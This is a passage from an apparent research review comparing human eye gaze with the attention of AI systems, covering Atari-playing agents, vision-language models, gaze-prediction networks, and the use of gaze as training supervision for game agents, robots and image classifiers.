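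This suggests that good play depends on more than the places people look at, though it doesn't prove that players used peripheral vision to watch the edges of the screen. They may have remembered where the cannon was, and a network can use clues that a player ignores. The 2025 study by Krauss and Yairi provides similar evidence. Agents that received only the 16% of the screen with the most predicted gaze played poorly in all six games. If human-like attention were enough to raise scores, that restriction should have done less harm.

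### Same score, different attention

Beylier and colleagues, who track each object's share of relevance over training, had no human gaze data. Their results still bear on the link with score, because they show that equally good agents can distribute their attention differently. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents trained with each of four algorithms first shifted their attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. PPO and QR-DQN agents both eventually reached about 400 points, but the bricks then received about 20% of the relevance in PPO agents and 60% in QR-DQN agents.

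To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers changed the color of the bricks. The QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while the PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which none of the agents relied on much, made no measurable difference. A test like this shows that the agent needed what the map highlighted, which the map alone can't establish.

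The same approach exposed behavior that the researchers hadn't intended to reward. They built a version of Pong with a second ball that had no effect on the reward. Trained agents relied mainly on the ball that mattered, but they still attended to the useless one. In 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both, agents usually went for the one with more relevance but sometimes chased the useless ball. Swapping the balls' colors didn't change their preferences. When the researchers rewarded agents for every hit of the second ball, both attention and behavior shifted toward it.

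A third case involved a simulated arm with 26 muscles that had to press one of four buttons. The agent relied more on signals from its joints than on vision, presumably because the buttons never moved and it could memorize the movements. Agents trained with buttons that changed position relied significantly more on seeing them. They also performed much worse, so the harder task may account for part of the difference.

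### An agent that has to choose where to look

These agents all see the whole screen, but the agent in *CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) sees only one patch at a time. At each step it chooses a game action and a position in a 5 by 5 grid, and it sees the patch of screen at that position. Its memory holds the last four patches. Larger eye movements take longer, as they do in people, and the agent can pause the game, as the Atari-HEAD players could. It learns from the game score, minus penalties for pausing and for large eye movements. Lorenz and colleagues set these penalties to match human data, so the agent isn't trained purely on the task.

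| Game | Non-expert people | CR-Eyes, no pausing | CR-Eyes, pausing allowed | Best 15-minute score in Atari-HEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 620 | 495 | 619 | 135,000 |
| Seaquest | 156 | 20 | 68 | 64,710 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,087 | 5,112 | 8,649 | 77,185 |

The agent comes close to the non-expert scores in two of the three games, but those scores are low. Zhang and colleagues list an earlier study in which people averaged about 8,500 points in Asterix and 20,000 in Seaquest. The benefit of pausing is also doubtful, because the agent gained the most points in H.E.R.O., where it learned not to pause at all. The two versions' scores may therefore differ for other reasons, such as chance in training.

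Over a whole game of Seaquest, people looked mostly at the center of the screen, while the agent looked mostly at the upper left. When Lorenz and colleagues cut the human recordings to the length of the agent's much shorter games, the heat maps of human and agent gaze looked more alike, but the scanpaths still differed. In one scene from Asterix, the agent's character is at the top left while the agent keeps looking at an empty area at the middle right. The agent also regularly missed approaching enemies that people would have watched.

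Lorenz and colleagues conclude that heat maps alone are not enough to evaluate this kind of behavior. Timing matters more when playing a game than when viewing a photograph. A glance at the right place a second too late may not save the player, but it looks the same on a heat map. The agent also has no peripheral vision to warn it that something is coming. On the Atari-HEAD players' screen, each grid cell would be about 9 degrees wide and 6 degrees high. That is much larger than the fovea, but people also see outside the fovea.

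The study gives no numerical score for how similar the scanpaths are, and most measures would be hard to apply because the agent and the player soon see different screens. Kümmerer and Bethge's method of scoring one fixation at a time could avoid this problem. Researchers would show the agent the patches a player had looked at, then check how highly it rated the patch the player looked at next.

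## Do vision-language models attend to what people look at?

Vision-language models can name many of the places people look at, and their choices change with the task roughly as people's do. In a September 2026 study, a model searched pictures for an object that wasn't there. The places it chose had a correlation of 0.45 with the fixations of people doing the same search, and 0.19 with those of people who viewed the same pictures without searching. But the order in which the model listed these places was almost unrelated to the order in which people searched them.

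Researchers compare vision-language models with human gaze either by asking a model where it would look or by reading its attention weights while it processes the picture. The two methods can give different results because the model's answer depends on its whole computation, while a set of attention weights describes only one step of it.

### Asking a model where it would look

Zhang compared two models, Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 4, with people on 4,887 photographs. The human search data came from COCO-Search18. A companion dataset, COCO-FreeView, has the fixations of ten other people who viewed the same pictures for five seconds each to prepare for a memory test. Zhang gave the models both tasks for each picture, asking them once to search for the object and once to remember the picture and point out where they would naturally look.

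Each picture therefore has two model maps and two human maps, which gives four comparisons. The table shows the average correlations.

| Pictures and model | Search prompt, search gaze | Search prompt, free gaze | Free prompt, free gaze | Free prompt, search gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target present, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Target present, Gemma | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Target absent, Qwen | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
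| Target absent, Gemma | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

Each prompt's maps best matched gaze from the corresponding task, either search or free viewing. This pattern, called a crossover, can't be explained by one kind of gaze being easier to predict or one prompt being better overall. If search fixations were just easier to predict, both prompts' maps would match them better than they match free-viewing fixations. If one prompt just produced better maps, its maps would be the better match for both kinds of gaze.

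The high correlations for visible targets may only show that the models can locate them. On the 2,413 pictures without the target, a model has to estimate where the object would usually be. In a photograph of a buffet table, Qwen looked for a missing bottle near the stacked plates, on the grounds that drinks are often placed near where people serve themselves.

Telling Qwen the target raised its correlation with where people searched in these pictures only from 0.35 to 0.45. This is a smaller benefit than the gap between 0.45 and 0.19 suggests, because those two numbers compare one model map with two kinds of human gaze. Much of what the model got right apparently applied to both tasks.

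Center bias may also contribute to the crossover. People's fixations were somewhat farther from the center when they searched than when they viewed freely, and the models favored the center only in free viewing. A model that avoided the center when searching would therefore show a small crossover even if it could not recognize bottles. Comparing each model map with human maps from other pictures would show how large this effect is.

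Zhang also subtracted each free-viewing map from the search map for the same picture, which shows where attention increased or decreased when the task changed. On target-absent pictures, the changes in Qwen's maps correlated with the changes in people's at 0.31, and the correlation was positive for 92% of the pictures. Gemma's figures were 0.25 and 87%. However, these figures would also rise if both people's and the models' attention moved away from the center during search.

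The vision-language models had no known training on gaze, yet they scored fairly close to models that did. A network trained on human fixations from the same dataset reached 0.68 on target-present search, 0.54 on target-absent search and 0.59 on free viewing. Qwen outscored it only on target-present search, where pointing at the object is enough. DeepGaze II, which was trained on free viewing, scored 0.24, 0.30 and 0.46. Its low search scores are expected because it receives no information about the target.

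Qwen writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Zhang measured what these texts were about. They were closer in meaning to the target's name during search, and to words such as "salient" and "striking" during free viewing. Zhang cautions that such texts don't necessarily reflect the underlying computation. The free-viewing prompt also asked for places likely to "draw your attention", so some of the language about eye-catching things may simply come from the prompt.

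### How much depends on the model and the prompt

On screenshots, the results varied far more between models. Song and colleagues used 1,980 images of web pages, desktop programs, phone apps and posters, which 62 people had viewed for seven seconds each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest correlation with human gaze, 0.41, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.34. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.14. UI-TARS 1.5 came last with 0.09, although ByteDance built it to operate interfaces.

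Eight of the nine models matched seven seconds of human viewing better than one second, while UI-TARS's scores hardly changed. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.22 to 0.41. Song and colleagues conclude that the models capture how people explore a screen but miss their first fixations. This may be because a model has the whole screenshot before it answers, but the prompt could also explain the result. It asked for 30 to 50 points, and a person makes only about three fixations in the first second. Once blurred, that many points will tend to match a broad map better than one concentrated on a few spots. A prompt that asked for only the first three places would help to separate these explanations.

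The models ranked differently in another study. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, asked four models for 20 to 25 weighted points on 33 street, indoor and outdoor scenes. Ten students had viewed each scene for ten seconds. A Gemini Pro model had the highest correlation, 0.57, ahead of GPT-4o with 0.52 and Claude with 0.43. The reversal could come from the different pictures, the different model versions or the output format. A model that mixed up horizontal and vertical coordinates would score poorly even if it had picked sensible places, so it would help to check first whether each model can point to a known object.

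The prompt is another cause of the match. Wang and Vallejo told the models to give high weights to faces, people, vehicles, hazards, animals and text, and to favor the center slightly. Human gaze is already known to favor all of these, so part of the match comes from the researchers' own knowledge. Because the prompt mentioned hazards, the study also can't show that GPT-4o shares a human tendency to notice danger, which they suggest as one reading of their results.

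Asking a model to imagine a particular viewer may not help much either. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict how a person would answer a question about a picture after seeing it for 80 milliseconds or with unlimited viewing time. These instructions changed between 9 and 60% of the answers, but didn't bring them closer to those of people in the stated condition. The experiment tested answers rather than gaze, but it is a reason to doubt that telling a model to "predict where people look in the first second" would make its predictions match where people look in that time.

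### Reading the attention weights

Zhang's second test used the attention weights from the prompt to the picture and gave weaker results. On target-absent pictures, Qwen's correlation with human search was 0.45 for its answers but 0.21 for its weights, and Gemma's was 0.40 for its answers but 0.15 for its weights. In free viewing, Qwen's weights correlated with human viewing almost as well as its answers did (0.42), but Gemma's reached only 0.13.

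Zhang reports that the crossover held in both models, though only in a limited sense for Qwen on target-absent pictures. There, the weights under the search prompt matched search gaze (0.21) better than free-viewing gaze (0.15), but the weights under the free-viewing prompt matched search gaze even better (0.29). The two prompts used different layers, which may explain this.

To find out which part of a model matters, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four small captioning models on the same data. Such a model has an encoder, which turns the picture into features, and a decoder, which writes the caption. The researchers combined two encoders with two decoders:

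- One encoder was a convolutional network (CNN), which builds up features from small neighborhoods of the picture. The other was a vision transformer (ViT), in which every patch can draw on every other patch.
- One decoder was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The other was a transformer with four layers of eight attention heads.

For each word of the caption, the decoder assigns weights to the cells of a 14 by 14 grid. The researchers averaged these weights over the words and compared the resulting map with the gaze of 49 people who viewed the same 200 photographs. Of them, 22 described the scene aloud, and the other 27 picked a person in it and said what that person was paying attention to. The models performed the same two tasks.

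The decoder made a bigger difference than the encoder. Models with an LSTM decoder reached 81 to 89% of the human ceiling, compared with 47 to 74% for models with a transformer decoder. With either decoder, the CNN encoder did better than the vision transformer. The transformer decoders were larger and deeper than the LSTMs, so their size may explain some of the gap.

The better-aligned maps were almost flat. Christian and colleagues measured how spread out each map was with its entropy:

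H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ / log 196

where pᵢ is the share of attention on cell i. H is 1 if every cell gets the same share and 0 if one cell gets everything, and 196 to the power H gives the effective number of cells in use. People's gaze was spread over about 18 cells in one task and 26 in the other. The transformer decoders used between 91 and 148 cells and the LSTMs about 195, which is practically the whole picture.

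A flat map can still score well because the researchers used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the cells' weights. If attention were even, each cell would get 0.51%. A map that gives 0.52% to a cell on a face and 0.50% to a cell in the sky ranks them correctly, though the difference would be invisible on a heat map and probably matters little to the caption.

The LSTM maps also changed little with the task. The maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75 in the LSTM models, 0.66 in people and 0.35 in the transformer models. Christian and colleagues count the larger change in the transformers' favor, since people's gaze changes with the task too. But the LSTMs were closer to the human figure, which is probably a little too low because different people did the two tasks. Unlike Zhang's, these models got extra training for the second task rather than an instruction,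 so their maps may have changed for reasons unrelated to the goal.

### A low ceiling and a strong center baseline

The best model's correlations with individual viewers were only 0.24 and 0.22. They amount to 89% of the ceiling because two people's maps of the same picture correlated at just 0.27 when the viewers followed someone's attention and 0.25 when they described the scene. A single person makes few fixations on a picture, so much of any one map is due to chance.

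This ceiling shows how well one person predicts another, but a group predicts a person much better. If every pair of people correlates at r, the average map of n people correlates with one more person at about

r · √n / √(1 + (n − 1) · r)

For the description task, the correlation between two viewers (r) is 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.47 between one viewer and the other 21 combined. The best model's correlation is 0.22, so it predicts a viewer nearly as well as one other person does, but less than half as well as the other viewers combined. Zhang's correlations look higher partly because they use maps pooled from ten people, which averages out much of the random variation.

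Simple baselines also come close to this ceiling. The center baseline here is the average fixation map of the other 199 pictures. To see what was left without it, Christian and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which remove what the model map m and the human map h both share with the center map c:

(r_mh − r_mc · r_hc) / √((1 − r_mc²) · (1 − r_hc²))

For the CNN with an LSTM in the description task, r_mh is 0.22, r_mc is 0.55 and r_hc is 0.23, which gives about 0.12. The researchers got 0.11 by doing the calculation separately for each viewer and picture. The table gives the scores as percentages of the human ceiling, and for the last two columns the researchers recalculated that ceiling in the same way.

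| Map | Others' attention | Description | Others' attention, center removed | Description, center removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT and LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| CNN and transformer | 74% | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT and transformer | 57% | 47% | 52% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |
| Center baseline | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
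| Outlines of people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

The center baseline beat all four trained models in the description task, and a map that marked only where the people were beat them all in the other task. After the center was removed, all four models still predicted something about the individual pictures, but the LSTM's advantage over the transformer shrank, and with a CNN encoder it was no longer reliable in the description task. Part of the LSTMs' lead therefore came from maps that resembled the center baseline.

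Molmo, a VLM from outside the study with about 7 billion parameters, kept most of its score when the center was removed. Of all the models, it seems to match best what people look at in a particular picture. Its maps also followed edges more closely than any other model's, so the match may not come from understanding the scene.

### Choosing the head

A transformer produces many attention maps, and researchers usually report the one most similar to human attention. Christian and colleagues picked the best of 32 heads in their transformer decoders and the best of 784 in Molmo. To keep luck from inflating the result, they chose each head on 160 of the pictures and scored it on the other 40, and repeated this five times. Luck added at most 0.003 to a correlation. The LSTM decoders have only one map each, so the selection favored the transformers, but the transformers still scored lower.

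This procedure prevents overfitting, but it doesn't make the chosen head typical. Suppose the correlations between a model's heads and gaze have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 32 heads would then typically reach about 0.2, and the best of 784 about 0.3, even on new pictures. A good score for the best head shows that the model computes something like a gaze map somewhere, but researchers would have to disable the head to test whether the model relies on it.

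Work on vision transformers without a language part shows more clearly how unusual such heads are. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, trained 36 of them on the same 1.28 million pictures. Half learned to name the object from labels, and the other half learned by DINO, a method that uses no labels. In DINO, a student network receives small and large crops of a picture, a teacher network receives only the large ones, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's settings are a running average of the student's.

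The researchers then showed the networks film clips that people had watched while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They treated the peak of each attention head's map as that head's gaze and measured its distance from people's gaze throughout the film. Only the 12-layer DINO networks came as close to typical human gaze as adults without autism did. Networks trained with labels were much farther away. Both kinds had the same architecture and were trained on the same pictures, so the training method must explain the difference.

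That comparison used only the five best heads of each network. In the later layers of the DINO networks, about 20% of heads focused on key points such as the main character's eyes. Another 60% covered whole figures, and the remaining 20% mostly attended to the background. So the attention of only a minority of heads resembles human gaze. An average over all the heads would look quite different, and a researcher who reported only the background heads could conclude that the same network does not attend to what people look at.

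### Choosing the human task

Researchers also have to choose how to measure human attention. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways. In it, 25 people sorted 60 pictures into categories such as lighthouse, office and desert three times. The first time they just looked, the second time they deliberately looked at the areas that mattered for their decision, and the third time they outlined those areas. The researchers compared the results with attribution maps from the same convolutional network, which had classified the same pictures.

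The network's maps correlated with people's drawings at 0.54, almost twice as high as with their ordinary gaze (0.28) or their deliberate gaze (0.29). People's ordinary gaze correlated with the drawings at only 0.39, so the network matched the drawings better than ordinary gaze did. People glance at the boats beside the lighthouse and at the center of the picture, but they leave these out when they mark what mattered.

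This conclusion also depends on the measure. When Müller and colleagues measured the overlap between only the top 5% of each map, drawings still matched the network best for single objects (0.53, against 0.40 for ordinary gaze). For landscapes, the drawings' overlap with the network was only 0.06, although their correlation with it was 0.55. A drawing of a desert may cover most of the sand and so correlate well with a broad attribution map, even if the two peak in different places.

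Gaze during a task therefore isn't a record of what people needed to answer, so a low match with it doesn't show that a model used the wrong evidence. For a VLM that describes a scene, the closest human comparison is probably the gaze of people describing the same scene, as in the work of Christian and colleagues.

### From places to order

The models' answers match people's fixations in place but hardly in order, at least in search. Zhang treated the top five points of each answer as a scanpath and compared it with people's first five fixations, using an edit distance that accounts for how far apart the places are. On target-absent pictures, both models' scanpaths scored about the same as the same points in random order. Zhang left out pictures with a visible target because people made only two or three fixations on them.

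The models matched the order of people's fixations better in free viewing than in search. This may be partly because, in free viewing, both the models' first points and people's first fixations were close to the center. In search, people still started near the center, but the models did not.

The test also put the models at a disadvantage, because the prompt asked them to rank places from most to least likely, which is different from the order in which a person would search them. A person who thinks a bottle is most likely to be on the far table may still check a nearer shelf first because it's on the way. Zhang doesn't report how well one person's search order predicts another's. If people search the same kitchen in very different orders, no model could do much better than chance.

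The other studies can't fill this gap. Song and colleagues blurred all the points into one map. Christian and colleagues had a sequence, since their decoders produce new weights for every word, but they averaged those weights across words. A natural next step would be to compare the weights for each word with where people looked as they said it. Yamamoto and colleagues' networks did follow human gaze over time, but they processed each frame of the film separately, with no memory of the previous one. The film supplies the timing, since people and the network can both move to a new face when it appears.

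A fairer test of fixation order would give a VLM the same reason people have to move their gaze, which is to see more of the picture clearly. Murlidaran and colleagues give their agent this reason by blurring whatever it hasn't looked at yet. Researchers could show an ordinary VLM a picture that is sharp only where a person has already looked, ask where it would look next, and compare its answer with that person's next fixation.

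## What changes when a model is trained on human gaze?

A model trained on recorded eye movements can predict human scanpaths well. Because it is trained to match them, a good score shows how predictable people's gaze is, not that human-like gaze arises from a task. Researchers also use human gaze as extra supervision for models trained for other tasks, such as playing a game or controlling a robot. The benefits vary widely. One method raised the scores of Atari agents by 95% on average in its original test in 2020, but by only 1.4% when another group retested it in 2025.

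### How gaze predictors learn

The direct method is to show a network a picture and the fixations so far, and train it to give a high probability to the place where the person looked next. In 2020, *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* took a less direct route. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. The model learned from COCO-Search18, the photographs in which people searched for clocks, forks and other objects:

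1. A ready-made vision network maps where it detects each of 134 kinds of object and background, once in the sharp picture and once in a blurred copy.
2. The agent starts with the blurred maps. After each fixation, it replaces the area around that point with the sharp version.
3. A policy network chooses the next fixation from these maps and the name of the target.
4. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's choices from human ones. The agent's reward is log D, where D is the probability the discriminator gives to a choice being human.

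If the discriminator gives a fixation an 80% chance of being human, the agent's reward is ln 0.8 = −0.22. At 10%, the reward is −2.30. The agent of Mnih and colleagues also learns from rewards, but this agent is gaze-trained because its reward depends on the discriminator's estimate and not directly on finding the target.

When two people searched the same picture, their scanpaths had an average Sequence Score, a measure of similarity, of 0.490. The model trained on human gaze scored 0.422 against people. An object detector that tends to look where it is most confident of finding the target scored 0.414, so training on gaze added little by this measure. The training made more difference to how directly the model's gaze reached the target. The straight-line distance to the target was 83% of the distance the model's gaze traveled, compared with 86% for people and 69% for the detector.

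The learned rewards suggest which clues guide a search. They were high around a laptop when the target was a computer mouse. When the target was a knife, forks distracted the model and cakes helped it. People may use the same clues, but a different reward could produce the same fixations. The researchers also barred the model from returning to places it had visited, so it can't explain why people rarely look at the same place twice during a search.

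The DeepGaze models use the direct method. DeepGaze II produces one map per picture, and DeepGaze III adds purpose-built parts that take earlier fixations into account. In July 2026, *DeepGaze3.5-VL* replaced those parts with a general VLM of about 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to continue a list of fixations. It writes each position as two percentages of the picture's width and height, so the point (50, 24) becomes the digits 5, 0, 2 and 4. The probability of a fixation is the product of the probabilities of its digits:

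p(x, y) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(y₁ | x₁, x₂) · p(y₂ | x₁, x₂, y₁)

If the model gives these four digits probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the fixation has a probability of 0.012. A uniform prediction would give each of the 10,000 possible points a probability of 0.0001.

General knowledge seems to help models predict gaze. Across VLMs from four families, those that scored higher on a broad test of visual reasoning also tended to predict gaze better after fine-tuning (rank correlation 0.93). On MIT1003, DeepGaze3.5-VL gained 2.18 bits per fixation over center bias, compared with 1.49 for a version of DeepGaze III with a larger vision network.

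### How much of human gaze is predictable?

When the prompt named a search target, the model gained 3.27 bits per fixation over center bias, compared with 2.15 bits for the free-viewing version on the same images. The search version typically gave the fixated place 9.6 times as much probability as center bias did, and the free-viewing version 4.4 times as much. Most of the difference came from images that contained the target. The search version gained 4.23 bits on those images and 2.29 bits on images without the target.

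*DeepGaze3.5-VL* concludes that people who can't find a target fall back on scanning that resembles free viewing. But similar gains on the two tasks only show that gaze is about equally predictable in both. People may still look at different places in each task, and Zhang's comparison suggests that they do.

The search score may also benefit from information that a person doesn't have at the start. In the sample training prompt, the model has to predict "exactly 2 fixation points" for somebody looking for a clock. Because the search ended so soon, the second fixation probably landed on the clock. If the test prompts also include the number of fixations, some of the 4.23 bits come from this hint.

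A model's gain is still useful as a lower limit on how predictable gaze is, since no model can predict better on average than the true probabilities. The limit depends on what information the model is given. DeepGaze3.5-VL had a larger gain on MIT1003 than Kümmerer and Bethge's map of other people's fixations, which gained 1.22 bits. This is partly because DeepGaze3.5-VL is also given where the viewer has just looked, though the two tests used different selections of pictures.

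To separate these sources of information, the researchers trained versions of the model with scrambled histories. One version was given earlier fixations drawn at random from all viewers of the picture, so it couldn't learn anything about order. Its gain fell from about 2.7 bits at the start to 0.25 by the twelfth fixation. Another version was given information about which places people tend to look at early or late, which added a fairly steady 0.3 to 0.6 bits. The full model was also given the viewer's own path, and its gain stayed roughly constant. Late in a viewing, a person's previous fixations therefore predict the next one better than the picture does.

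Giving the model the viewer's identity added only 0.09 bits. This probably understates how much people differ, because the model can already infer some of a viewer's habits from their earlier fixations.

The researchers also changed the last fixation's duration in the model's input, and nothing else. At 50 milliseconds, the prediction was spread over the equivalent of about 750 of the 10,000 points, and at 600 milliseconds over about 1,640. They call this a counterfactual intervention, but they intervened only on the model. In people, a long pause may be a sign of indecision rather than its cause. They acknowledge that the model doesn't reveal the mechanisms of gaze without further analysis.

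### Knowledge that the output doesn't use

A gaze predictor's output can be much worse than what its network has learned. In *Learned but Not Read*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict all the fixations of a search at once. One part of the model outputs the coordinates of each fixation. Another part learns a probability map for each fixation during training, but the model normally doesn't use these maps to produce a scanpath. The researchers took the coordinates from the maps instead, without changing the network's weights.

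| Source of the fixations | ScanMatch | Correlation with human map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 0.364 | 0.137 |
| Average position on the map | 0.473 | 0.328 |
| Average position on a sharpened map | 0.504 | 0.461 |
| Sharpened map, adjusted stopping rule | 0.519 | 0.458 |
| Always the center | 0.246 | 0.341 |
| Other people | 0.539 | 0.470 |

Sharpening helps because an average can fall between two likely places. Suppose a map assigns a probability of 0.6 to a point 100 pixels from the left and 0.4 to one at 300. The average position is 180 pixels, where there may be nothing to see. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.69 and 0.31, which moves the average to 162, closer to the more likely point.

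Sharpening also makes a model follow the most typical path, which tends to raise its ScanMatch score even when people's paths vary more. But the scanpaths did reach the target more often. The share that landed on it within the first three fixations, not counting the starting point, rose from 24% to 57% with the plain average and to 78% with sharpening, compared with 83% for people.

Guo, Du and colleagues designed the method after seeing results on these test pictures, so they treat the numbers in the table as exploratory. They then kept the sharpening rule unchanged and applied it to target-absent searches, where it raised ScanMatch by 0.045 without altering the length of any path. But a predictor that chooses one fixation at a time did best with its original method, which takes the highest point of each map. A network that produces a poor scanpath may therefore still have learned where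 people look.

### Gaze as a hint for players and robots

In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy a person's actions, but it can easily copy them for the wrong reason. If the training videos show a car's dashboard, a driving agent may learn to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on, because that light is always on when the driver brakes. Gaze recordings could prevent this by showing that the driver was looking at a traffic light.

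In the study that introduced Atari-HEAD, Zhang and colleagues used predicted human gaze to mask the screen and fed the masked image to the agent alongside the original. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020) reports the improvement as 115%. Percentages like this depend heavily on games with very low starting scores. In Breakout, the agent went from 1.3 to 16.1 points, a gain of 1,138%. If 115% is the plain average over the 20 games, Breakout alone accounts for about half of it.

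Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, found that part of the improvement had nothing to do with gaze. When they fed the ordinary screen into the extra pathway, the agent still did better than a plain imitator, because the network was larger. Their own method adds no parameters. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = (1 − α) · action error + α · KL(human gaze‖network's map)

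The network is penalized both for missing what the player looked at and for attending elsewhere, because its attention map must sum to one. If the player looks only at the ball and the network puts half its weight on the bricks, the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. It reaches zero only when the two maps are identical. The paper's description of the penalty as applying to misses but not to attention elsewhere is therefore not quite accurate.

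With this penalty, scores rose by 95% for plain imitation and by 390% (standard error about 200 percentage points) for a method that infers a reward from ranked games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the penalty didn't improve the reward-inferring method, and the network covered only one of the two areas that people looked at.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) retested these ideas on 15 games with new recordings, because plain imitation had done poorly on Atari-HEAD. It also tested a version in which the training images showed the player's previous action, a misleading cue like the brake light. The table shows average gains over plain imitation.

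| Method | Use of gaze | Normal games | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Extra input channel | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| AGIL, from Zhang and colleagues | Masked image in a second pathway | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Penalty from Saran and colleagues | Training only | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GABRIL | Training only, matches activity to gaze | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO | None, hides objects at random in training | 13.0% | 11.3% |

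The older methods' gains nearly disappeared, but the recordings, baselines and settings all differed from the earlier studies, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. In the normal games, GABRIL did no better on average than OREO, which uses no gaze data. GABRIL lowered the score in three games, including Assault (from 985 to 951). Its advantage was clearer when there was a misleading cue, but it didn't fully offset the cue's effect. In Demon Attack, the cue cut the plain imitator's score from 734 to 263, and GABRIL raised it only to 437.

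Robot studies report more consistent gains. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) added a similar penalty to a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Its success rate on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks, rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. The gaze data came from a network that predicts where people look in first-person video, so the researchers didn't have to record people looking at the robot's scenes.

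*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) replaced these predictions with gaze recorded from 20 people as they operated a robot through its cameras. Average success on 18 real tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. On LIBERO-Spatial, it rose from 57.9% to 69.6%. The starting point is much lower than in the earlier study, so the gains in the two studies aren't directly comparable. The operators saw one camera view at a time, and the researchers projected their gaze into the others. When the projection was unreliable, the researchers used the center of the image instead, so some of the supervision was center bias rather than gaze.

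These robots don't need gaze data once they are trained. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) trains a small model to predict where a person would look, and the robot continues to use those predictions after training.

### Classifiers and human attention

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the attribution maps of 84 image classifiers with maps of what people consider important. The human maps came mainly from ClickMe, a game in which a player clicks on parts of a picture until a neural network can name the object. The maps therefore record mouse clicks, not eye movements, and players may have learned to click on what helps a network.

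The classifier most aligned with the players scored 38%, on a scale where 100% is the agreement between two halves of the players. Among classifiers more accurate than that one, alignment fell as accuracy rose, and one with 85.8% accuracy scored only 22%. Half of the classifiers scored no higher than the average click map, which mostly reflects center bias.

Fel and colleagues then trained four networks to match the click maps while learning to classify. A vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. For two of the other networks, they confirmed that the same training recipe without click maps only matched published accuracy. The transformer lacked this check, so the recipe itself could explain part of its accuracy gain.

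The training aimed to produce this higher alignment, so a separate test is more informative. People and networks had to decide whether a picture showed an animal when only some of its important pixels were visible. As more pixels became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose in a way that was more like people's, although it had never trained on human answers to this task.

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) adjusted only the attention layers of a vision transformer, using maps of mouse movements that stand in for fixations. Accuracy stayed the same, and the network's attention became more human-like than that of a control trained on maps paired with the wrong pictures. The changes were small. Human attention is more concentrated than the network's, and training closed about a tenth of that gap.

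The network also went from slightly favoring large objects to slightly favoring small ones, as people do. Knights argues that copying the maps can't easily explain this reversal. But people's maps favor small objects, so even partial copying could cause it.

The same approach failed with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that convolutional networks lack a separate attention mechanism that can be adjusted safely. Yet Fel and colleagues improved both alignment and accuracy in a ResNet-50, so the training method probably caused at least part of the failure. The failure doesn't show that human-like attention harms accuracy, because the network never acquired human-like attention.

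Li and colleagues gave a classifier human gaze data along with each picture, which raised accuracy on their small pictures from about 81% to 84%. Gaze indicates roughly where the object is, so a useful control would mark the object's location without using gaze.

### Is gaze a good target for a machine that sees everything?

A machine that sees the whole image sharply doesn't need to point a fovea at anything. Krauss and Yairi's work on Atari players suggests that people also use things they aren't looking at. A machine that copies gaze too closely could learn to ignore those things. This may be why Pani and colleagues found that gaze works best as a soft constraint, one the robot can override when its task requires it.

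Gaze seems most useful as a hint about relevance when demonstrations are few or contain misleading cues. For classifiers, asking people what mattered may work better. Müller and colleagues found that a network's attribution maps matched the areas people outlined almost twice as well as they matched people's gaze, and Fel and colleagues' large gains in alignment came from training on clicks. None of these studies tested this directly by training the same classifier once on clicks and once on eye movements.

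Human gaze is a more natural training target for a machine with a fovea than for a whole-image model, because the machine has to choose where to look. The robots in *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) see sharply only around a gaze point, and they learned where to place it from recordings of human gaze. They matched or outperformed robots with uniformly sharp vision, needed much less computation and were less easily distracted by irrelevant objects.

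## What does human-like gaze reveal about how a model decides?

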